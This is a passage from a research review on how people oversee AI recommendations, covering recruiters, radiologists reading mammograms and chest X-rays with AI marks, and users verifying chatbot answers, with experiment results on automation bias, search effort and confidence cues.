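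He randomly gave the recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or one that was always right, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. After 12 practice applications with feedback, they assessed 32 without feedback. The figures in the table are his estimated differences added to the averages for recruiters without AI, and they exclude 19 people who failed an attention check.

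| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The recruiters with the weaker AI made slightly more correct decisions than those with the better one, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). The difference is clearer when the score also counts how confident they were (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments). These results only weakly support the claim that better AI led to worse decisions.

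The effect on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. The AIs were assigned at random, so the difference must come from the AI's quality or its description. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have slowed people down, and there is little sign that the better one made them less attentive than usual. Recruiters with the weaker AI opened hardly any more of the CV, so a click log would have missed almost all of the change.

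Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate scored 74%, far below what they would have scored by accepting all its recommendations. Recruiters with the weaker AI, which was 75% accurate, scored little better than the AI alone. Even recruiters whose AI was always right, and who had read that it was right more than 99% of the time, overruled it in 15% of cases.

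The published averages imply that recruiters with the 85% AI corrected about half of its errors but overturned about 22% of its right answers. By the formula, they could have overturned no more than about 9% to break even at that rate of correction. The same calculation implies that recruiters with the 75% AI corrected about 95% of its errors and overturned 31% of its right answers. These figures are rough, since 95% seems implausibly high for people who got only 72% of applications right by themselves.

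A wish to save effort can't explain these results, since recruiters would have earned a larger bonus for less work by accepting every recommendation from the 85% AI. They probably overestimated how well they could judge mathematical ability from a CV. A reviewer can misjudge *d* and *f* as well as *p*, and if she does, encouraging her to check more will make her decisions worse.

Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. The instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentage: the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters may have responded to the wording rather than the percentage. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

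### Adjusting without new information

The recruiters' CVs contained little evidence of mathematical ability, and the AI had already drawn on the same survey data. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022) found a similar problem in an experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants read short personal profiles and predicted how well the people described had done in a mathematics test. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and the researchers chose estimates that were almost the same for both sources.

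When participants had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by 7 percentage points. They were also more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. They adjusted the model's estimates less than a person's, although the two sets of estimates were nearly identical.

They were also less likely to adjust the estimates that were furthest from the truth, and made smaller changes when they did. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs, the researchers call this probably the most problematic result, because a human monitor is supposed to act as an emergency brake. The experiment's design may partly explain it. An estimate based on a short profile will be badly wrong when someone's score is unusual for that profile, and participants had only the profile, so they had no evidence that could have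 alerted them to the largest errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who second-guess an algorithm using the same facts than about people who can look up more information.

### Information only the reviewer has

A reviewer can add more when she has information the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a simple mathematical example. Two clues each take a random value between 0 and 1, and a case is bad if they add up to 1 or more. The algorithm has one clue and the reviewer has the other. Suppose both kinds of mistake matter equally. The best either can do alone is to call a case bad when the clue exceeds one half, which is right 75% of the time. If the algorithm passes on only that verdict, and the reviewer overrules it whenever her own clue points strongly enough the other way, they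 are right 87.5% of the time. To do this, she must overrule it in a quarter of all cases.

But the reviewer may be afraid to overrule the algorithm. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a mistake is worse for her if she made it against the algorithm's recommendation. A judge who releases a defendant despite a warning, for example, may face more criticism if the defendant commits another crime. If this extra penalty is twice as large as the loss from the mistake itself, the reviewer in the example overrules the algorithm in only an eighth of cases, and accuracy drops to about 84%. As the penalty grows, she uses less of her own information and accuracy falls towards 75%. She may have read and understood everything, so a rule requiring her to search more would not help.

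One proposal, based on a theoretical result, is that the algorithm should sometimes give no recommendation, especially when it is least certain. With no recommendation to contradict, the reviewer can act on what she knows without being penalized for disagreeing. Other procedures instead make it harder to accept a recommendation.

It is harder to find out whether real reviewers have useful information of their own. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (*Discretion in the Loop*, 2025) looked for this information in a trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used software that flagged students at risk of failing. The university randomly assigned 520 students to an intensive advising programme and 517 to ordinary advising. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with the first group and recorded what they did at each from a list of 20 actions, such as sending a student to an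 instructor.

The researchers reasoned that if advisers use only the information available to the algorithm, then among students who look the same in the university's records, an adviser's choice of action should be unrelated to how the students later fare. If the two are related, the advisers may have known something more. The researchers found a relationship for five of the actions, and they estimate that two in three of the actions advisers took were plausibly based on this extra knowledge. The advisers' notes support this, with mentions of money troubles, career goals and personal circumstances that don't appear in the records.

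Schechtman and colleagues stress that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that an expert targeted an action well, and they prove that observational data alone can't establish this. For example, if advisers sent students to their instructors at random and the visits raised grades, the visits would be related to later results even though the advisers had used no special knowledge.

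After six years, students in the programme had a graduation rate 7% higher than those with ordinary advising. But they received a package of extra support, and Georgia State was the only one of 11 institutions in the wider trial with significant benefits. The researchers also had no record of the software's past risk predictions, so they couldn't tell when an adviser had disagreed with it or which of the two had been right.

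## Radiologists reading mammograms with AI marks

A partial check can be more useful than a full one if it covers the places where errors are likely. Developers of AI for mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, try to direct radiologists to those places by having the AI mark suspicious regions. A radiologist looks at the marks and may spend less time on the rest of the breast, which does harm only if a part she skips contains a cancer.

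### Turning eye movements into coverage

A mammogram has no files to open, so researchers track the radiologist's eye movements. The main study of this kind is *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025). It started from *fixations*, moments when the gaze rests on one spot.

The researchers then drew a circle around each fixation, with a radius of 2.5 degrees of visual angle (about 2.6 centimetres for someone sitting 60 centimetres from the screen), and measured how much of the breast lay inside at least one circle. Areas where circles overlap count only once, so ten fixations on the same lump cover little more than one does. Coverage here means the share of the breast examined, whereas with job applicants it meant how evenly people spread their looks. The time spent on a lesion (an abnormal area) is closer to depth.

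These percentages can't be compared between studies. Radiologists reading without AI covered about 11% of the breast by this measure, while the typical figures for three radiologists reading chest X-rays in another study ranged from 47% to 68% of the lungs. The chest X-ray study counted every small square that the gaze path crossed, including those crossed between fixations. Radiologists also notice things at the edge of their vision, so those who covered 11% of the breast were not necessarily blind to the other 89%.

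Longer fixations don't always mean a better search. *Visual search behaviour of readers interpreting mammograms with known different difficulty* (Jiang, Trieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixations were longest on the cases that were difficult for both radiologists and an AI.

### Better detection from a narrower search

Gommers and colleagues recruited 12 breast-screening radiologists from 10 institutions, with 4 to 32 years of experience. The radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a commercial AI system that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100.

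| Average | Without AI | With AI | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 | < 0.001 |
| Sensitivity (cancers found) | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity (healthy women cleared) | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Fixation time on the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first fixation on the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |

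The AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen woman with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen woman without it. With AI, readers ranked about 3% of such pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7% without it. They missed 115 cancers in 900 readings with AI, compared with 165 without it, but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

The share of the breast that radiologists looked at fell by about a seventh when they used AI. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, a report on a radiology news site, gives the example of a radiologist who looked at 12.3% of a healthy woman's mammogram without AI and 9.2% with it, and correctly cleared her both times. Radiologists did not look at the lesions any sooner with AI. They chose when to switch on the region marks, and tended to look over more of the breast before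 doing so than afterwards. Coverage might fall further if the marks were displayed from the start.

In this experiment, radiologists searched less of the image and did better, but the AI was very good. In an editorial quoted by AuntMinnie, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School points out that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists who used it, so they could have trusted it more. He adds that it could have run at a setting that flagged every cancer in the test and only half of the healthy women, leaving the other half's mammograms unread. But the test contained only 75 cancers, and a program that finds all 75 could still miss about 4% of cancers in general.

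Real screening also involves far fewer cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that Wolfe uses a rate of about 0.4%. If the sensitivity and specificity in the table held at that rate, a radiologist reading 1,000 mammograms without AI would find, on average, 3.3 of the 4 cancers and recall about 110 healthy women for more tests. With AI, she would find 3.5 and recall about 89. But radiologists who seldom see cancer may search differently from those who see it in half their cases.

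### Deliberately wrong ratings

Two years earlier, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what happens when the advice is wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

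| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column assumes that the other two refer to the 40 test mammograms. Anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, and only the most experienced group did at least that well. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions.

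The table doesn't show how much of the drop came from the wrong suggestions because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not compare these ratings with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the others, radiologists would have rated them less accurately anyway. The standard was also strict, since a radiologist who chose a neighbouring category counted as wrong even if the woman's treatment would have been the same. Still, a fall of 60 percentage points is hard to explain without the wrong suggestions.

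The results of the two experiments are compatible. Gommers and colleagues used a real, mostly accurate AI, compared each radiologist with and without it, and tracked their eye movements. Dratsch and colleagues used a simulated AI that was wrong 30% of the time, and measured only the ratings. Gommers and colleagues averaged over 75 cancers, most of which the AI detected, so their average is weak evidence of how radiologists read the few it missed.

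### Cancers without a mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on AI errors. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 cases, and in another 14 it had marked something in a woman without cancer.

For the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, equivalent to finding 5 or 6 of them instead of 10. The medical students who prescribed dangerous drugs when no alert appeared made similar errors, but these readers had already shown that they could find most of the cancers unaided.

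They also made slightly fewer fixations on these cases, 0.44 a second rather than 0.47. The researchers, quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), conclude that readers missed the cancers because they searched with less effort. That may be right, but a 6% drop in fixations is small compared with the loss of nearly half the detections. An average over the whole image also can't show whether a reader never looked at the cancer or looked at it and dismissed it.

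False marks did less damage. In the 14 cases where the AI had marked the mammogram of a woman without cancer, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three AI marks, scored only 10 to 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked a region for recall without AI, and two did with it. The readers may have been reassured by the low scores, or by the lack of an AI mark on the region that had worried them.

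Both changes mean that readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Everyone used the AI in that round, so they may just have become more reluctant to recall anyone. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because recalls fell by 32 percentage points for the missed cancers and by 18 for the falsely marked cases. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, so the results describe how people respond to its errors, not how well they would do with it in a clinic. Pesapane points out in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that one week after this study appeared in *Radiology*, the journal published another in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists.

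Experience seems to protect people better against false marks than against missing ones, because an expert can reject a mark only if there is one to look at. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's blood vessels. When the AI marked something harmless, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. But wrong advice that experts can see still misleads them sometimes. The very experienced radiologists in the 2023 experiment got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. In a later study from Milan, readers followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

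### Chest X-rays and a reader who followed the boxes

AI marks can widen the search rather than narrow it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected lesions and again, at least two weeks later, without boxes. When a box correctly marked a lesion, their eyes reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and they looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

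The researchers describe this as finding fast and then verifying thoroughly. But all the radiologists read with boxes first, so practice may have made them quicker and less thorough in the second session, without boxes. That would exaggerate the effect of the boxes on time and coverage, but it wouldn't explain why the radiologists found the lesions sooner with boxes.

The researchers set artificial boxes to mark 80% of the 120 lesions and to leave 80% of the 60 healthy images unmarked, and they told the radiologists these rates. That left 24 lesions with no box on them, and half of the images showing these lesions had a box in the wrong place. The published percentages imply the following counts.

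| Radiologist | Median reading time with boxes | Agreed with the boxes | Unmarked lesions found with boxes / without (of 24) | All images correct with boxes / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 s | 71% | 17 / 14 | 79% / 77% |
| 2 | 5.2 s | 95% | 2 / 16 | 81% / 74% |
| 3 | 13.2 s | 77% | 13 / 11 | 82% / 72% |

(The reading times are for images with a correctly marked lesion.)

Radiologist 2 read quickly and almost always agreed with the boxes. With them, this radiologist found only 2 of the 24 unmarked lesions, compared with 16 without them, but got 13 more images right overall and found 97 lesions instead of 95, so following the boxes made sense for total accuracy. But accepting every box would have given 80% correct, so the hospital would have gained almost nothing from having this radiologist check them. The other two radiologists found slightly more unmarked lesions with the boxes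 than without.

The main gaze analysis covers only correctly marked lesions, so it can't show whether Radiologist 2 missed the unmarked lesions by looking at less of the lungs. On the images it covers, this radiologist looked at somewhat more of the lungs with boxes (53%) than without them (47%).

### Whether the eyes or the opinion changed

An AI mark shows a radiologist where to look and indicates that the AI rated the area as suspicious. She may detect more cancers because she examines an area she would otherwise have missed, or because she gives more weight to a shadow she would have seen anyway.

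Neither of the two main mammography experiments can separate the effect of a changed search from the effect of the advice itself. Gommers and colleagues measured eye movements, but their AI both changed where radiologists looked and gave them advice. Because the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it, they could have improved just by moving their ratings towards its scores, without looking anywhere new. The team also sorted missed cancers by whether the reader had never looked at them, looked too briefly to recognise them, or looked long enough and dismissed them. They found no clear difference in any of these errors between readings with and without AI. Dratsch and colleagues varied the advice but did not measure search. They planned to use eye tracking later, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (2023).

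An experiment with simpler images comes closer to isolating search. In Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, 163 people, mostly recruited online, looked for a letter T among Ls on a grey background that imitated breast tissue. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group saw no marks. The other two saw a red circle whenever there was a T, and the circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other.

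| | No circles | Right 25% of the time | Right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the T, all images | 63% | 67% | 78% |
| Found it when the circle was on it | – | 84% | 89% |
| Found it when the circle was elsewhere | – | 62% | 42% |
| Time to answer "no T", circle present | – | 4.5 s | 3.3 s |

The group with reliable circles found 15 percentage points more of the targets than the group without circles, but did much worse than that group when the circle was in the wrong place. When there was no T to find, they also gave up sooner than the group without circles, which took 4.4 seconds. So they apparently missed targets because they stopped looking early.

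Unreliable circles also drew people's attention but did almost no harm, so drawing the eye to the wrong place did not cause this harm by itself. People cut their search short only when they had good reason to trust the marks. For the group with reliable circles, this partial search was part of a strategy that helped on average, though continuing to search would have taken only a second or so. The participants were not radiologists, and a missed letter has no consequences.

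Marks can also change how people interpret something they have already found. In one experiment in Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass when the image had a wrong mark on it. They had found the mass, so a more complete search would not have helped. The same laboratory has seen this effect in some of its other experiments but not all.

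To separate the two influences, researchers would need to change how people search while keeping the AI's advice the same. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) did nearly this in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Everyone received the same advice, which was wrong for six X-rays, but half could also open a card listing regions and signs to check.

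When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the image more often than those without it (8.5 times compared with 6.0) and spent longer on the image (5.1 seconds compared with 4.3). They rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for the others. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence of better diagnosis. The card also told people what signs to look for, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that looking longer was enough on its own.

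## People checking chatbot answers against sources

A chatbot's answer is usually a paragraph of fluent text in which a wrong sentence reads much like a right one. The evidence may be on another website or missing altogether. The answer also rarely comes with a list of what to check, like the card in the chest X-ray experiment that listed the regions and signs doctors should check.

For an experiment in *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) prepared a right and a wrong answer to a question about how much labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, people normally take. The wrong answer gives a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100, a usual dose of 1,000 to 2,000 instead of 200 to 400, and a similarly inflated upper limit. Both answers end with the same advice to consult a health professional. To check the answer, a reader has to pick out the three doses,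 decide which of them matter to her, and find a page that gives them. If she confirms only the starting dose, she has checked only part of the answer. If the answer cites several pages, she also has to work out which page is meant to support which dose.

In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026), participants often relied on a chatbot's answers only provisionally, because the answers were easy to get but harder to inspect. A dashboard, by contrast, displays the figures behind a recommendation.

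### Passages, explanations or both

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and verifying each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

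Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short explanation by ChatGPT with a verdict. A fourth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim, and a fifth saw both the passages and the explanation. The model was GPT-3.5 from July and August 2023. Its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

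| What people saw | Correct overall | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both sides | 69% (calculated) | 73% | 56% | – |
| Passages and explanation | 77% (calculated) | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

On average, the explanation was as useful as the passages and took less than half the time. But when the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had no help. The claims ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people, as the first row shows, so the fair comparison is within each column. A correct explanation raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 14.

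People who read the explanations would have scored 78% if they had accepted every verdict. They scored slightly less because they overturned 13% of the right verdicts and only 35% of the wrong ones. To reach 78% while overturning that many right verdicts, they would have had to overturn about 46% of the wrong ones.

People who had both the passages and the explanation did as well as the explanation group when ChatGPT was right, but worse than people who had only the passages when it was wrong. ChatGPT had written its explanations from those same ten passages, so the explanation added a verdict but no new evidence. ChatGPT was also less accurate when the passages lacked some of the evidence needed, with 68% of its verdicts right, compared with 80% when the evidence was complete.

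People with both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the passages, but they may already have had the verdict in mind when they did. Si and colleagues conclude that having both brings no extra benefit. However, with 16 people in each group, the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the group with both has the highest calculated total in the table.

Reading arguments for both sides made people much less likely to accept a wrong verdict from ChatGPT, but it also lowered their accuracy by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT had got right. ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a false statement, so readers had to guess which side to believe.

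People who had only ChatGPT's explanation often caught its errors. In 41% of the cases where they rightly rejected a wrong explanation, they had noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then said he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, New York.

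Across all the groups, the time people took was almost unrelated to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.10), but among people with only the explanation, slower judgements tended to be less accurate (−0.54). Rereading an explanation brings no new evidence, and people may also take longer over claims they find difficult.

### Choosing a car with a chatbot or a search engine

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) let people look for evidence themselves, whereas the researchers in Si's experiment chose it for them. In the spring of 2023, 90 people imagined running a delivery service and made five choices, each between two cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length, measured with the rear seats folded down. The researchers randomly gave each person an ordinary search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered questions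 in sentences.

The first four pairs of cars were routine. The fifth included a Toyota 4Runner, and GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up. This made the 4Runner look smaller than the other car, although it was roomier.

| | Search engine | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per choice | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on routine pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the misleading pair | 93% | 47% |

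People using GPT-3.5 made fewer queries but asked for more in each one, often the whole comparison at once. They rated it as reliable as the other group rated the search engine, so those who got wrong figures probably didn't know the figures were wrong.

On the misleading pair, 30 of the 51 people with GPT-3.5 made a single query. Most of them pasted in the question from the instructions, and 23 got a wrong answer and accepted it. The 11 people who made four or more queries all chose correctly, but this doesn't show that more searching helps people detect errors, because every one of their queries returned a right answer. Their extra queries kept them from getting a wrong answer, probably because they asked for one measurement at a time. Nobody in the experiment asked again after receiving a wrong answer. Repeating the same question would not have exposed the error, because the tool gave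 identical answers to identical questions.

A second experiment tested whether a warning would make people ask again. It used the older GPT-3 because that model gave a probability for each word or number. The researchers highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or less. One group saw only the red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the more probable measurements, and a third saw plain text. The experiment had 120 participants, and the last of their three pairs was again misleading.

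In the misleading pair, 26% of people chose the right car without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting alone, and 58% with red and green. Among people whose first query covered the whole comparison, 15 of 31 with highlighting made a useful follow-up query, compared with 2 of 19 without it. On the routine pair just before, when the first answer was right, 5 of 24 with highlighting and 2 of 19 without it did so. The red highlighting therefore prompted people to check mainly when the first answer was wrong.

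This is better evidence that looking further improves decisions than the click counts from Graz, because the researchers assigned the highlighting at random and it changed both people's searching and their decisions. It isn't conclusive, since there were only two cars and anyone who distrusted the red figure could simply have switched to the other car. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because the researchers gave the model correct measurements for every query except the first one on the misleading pair. A second question therefore corrected the error, whereas a chatbot outside the laboratory may repeat it.

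### Other ways of showing uncertainty

Later experiments with confidence cues have had weaker results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 American graduates eight difficult medical questions with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding whether to accept it.

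The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays. One had no uncertainty information, and another gave a single percentage for the whole answer. A third shaded each word according to the model's uncertainty for that word. The fourth was a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.

People with the shaded words agreed with the model more often than those with no uncertainty information (73% compared with 67%). People with the diagram agreed about as often as the control group but looked up less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%, and the figure for link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question. (The paper describes this as the share of questions on which someone clicked, but one of its error ranges runs past 100%, so it may be an average number of clicks.)

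The diagram reduced searching but hardly changed accuracy. People with the diagram were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the control group. The diagram may have made up for the missing searches, or the searches may not have helped. The questions were hard, and some links were broken. One participant who reported verifying carefully on the web and feeling very confident got half the answers right. The percentages in the diagram came from the model itself, so people who relied on them had replaced outside evidence with the model's own estimate.

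Warren and colleagues tested simpler labels on a much larger sample. In June 2025, 5,151 American adults looked at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the blood-pressure drug. The researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, so the results don't depend on any particular model. They attached signs of high or low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

People rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence cue at 3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5, and those with a low-confidence cue at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The uninformative cue therefore shifted ratings by only 0.15 points, as much as actual correctness did. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of cue no longer had a significant effect on their trust. Participants were judging someone else's conversation, so the experiment doesn't show what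 they would have looked up or decided for themselves.

People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, who variously took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. One assumed that a system showing high confidence had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

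Hedged wording in a chatbot's answers may not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier work in which hedging made people less likely to accept answers but no more accurate.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether sources do better. In August 2024, 308 people answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. The researchers had prepared its answers with GPT-4o and its links with the search tool Perplexity a few weeks earlier. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but agreed not to search elsewhere.

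| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

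Explanations made people more likely to agree with the chatbot's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. As in the fact-checking experiment, people who had both explanations and sources did about as well as people who had only sources.

Sources also made people more confident, even when Theta was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a large experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had a similar result. According to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), it found that links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or invented, so a link can reassure people who never open it.

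Of Kim's 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People who opened a source also took about twice as long over each question, counting right and wrong answers together. As in the Graz study, participants chose how much to look up, so opening sources may not have caused these differences.

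In the other 63% of these cases, people opened at least one source and still accepted a wrong answer. The linked pages were mostly accurate and relevant, although the researchers had not checked every statement in them. Some people may have stopped reading before they reached the relevant line, like the medical students who opened a drug's entry and missed the warning. Others may have opened only one of the three links and found nothing on the point.

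Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People agreed with the self-contradictory answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent wrong ones. The contradictions occurred naturally and in only three questions, so those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Even so, most people accepted answers they could have refuted without searching.

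### Clicks in everyday use

People open even fewer sources when nobody has asked them to evaluate an answer. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked a source in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing altogether after seeing a page with a summary (26% compared with 16%).

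Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the same records. The differences remained after they adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits, but they make no causal claim. They collected the summaries in April by rerunning the searches, so some people may have originally seen a different summary or none. They also matched clicks against only the first three sources in each summary.

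The 1% counts clicks on a summary's sources, not how many people checked the summary. Pew's records also don't show whether a summary was right, what the person wanted to know or what she did with the answer. Someone who reads that a shop closes at six may have no reason to look further. Someone who doubts a summary may run another search or go straight to a site she trusts, and neither counts as a click on the source. A person who does click may want to read more about the subject rather than test the summary. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, notes a similar limit in its records, which contain what users type next but mostly not what they believe or decide.

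*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), a user study of several chatbots, found higher but still low rates of checking. ChatGPT's users checked the most, hovering over about 22% of references and clicking about 12%. But most satisfaction ratings were above 4, even for systems with less accurate references.

People say they check chatbot answers more often than click logs show. In Warren and colleagues' May 2025 survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, 1.4% said they always verified answers and 3.9% said they never did, with nearly everyone else in between. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% said they always verified. The gap between the two surveys is so wide that it probably reflects who answered and how the researchers asked. Many people may also count thinking for a moment or asking a friend as verification, which click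 logs don't record.

Readers who don't open the sources a chatbot cites won't notice the bad ones. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), experts reviewed a government-funded information service before its launch and objected to a cited source in more than a third of the web-search answers they examined. The answers were often fluent and relevant, so a reader could not have detected the problem from the text.

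### When errors become rarer

The error rates in these experiments depend on the models used and the questions the researchers chose. GPT-3.5 in 2023 got 22% of deceptive claims wrong, and Kim and Villavicencio deliberately made half the answers wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. The experiments still show how people respond to wrong answers, but not how often people will encounter them.

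In both Si's and Kim's experiments, adding an explanation to the sources helped people when the model was right and misled them when it was wrong. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the gain outweighs the harm once the model is right more than about 58% of the time. Current models easily exceed that on ordinary factual questions, so explanations probably now improve people's accuracy overall but make the model's remaining errors harder to catch.

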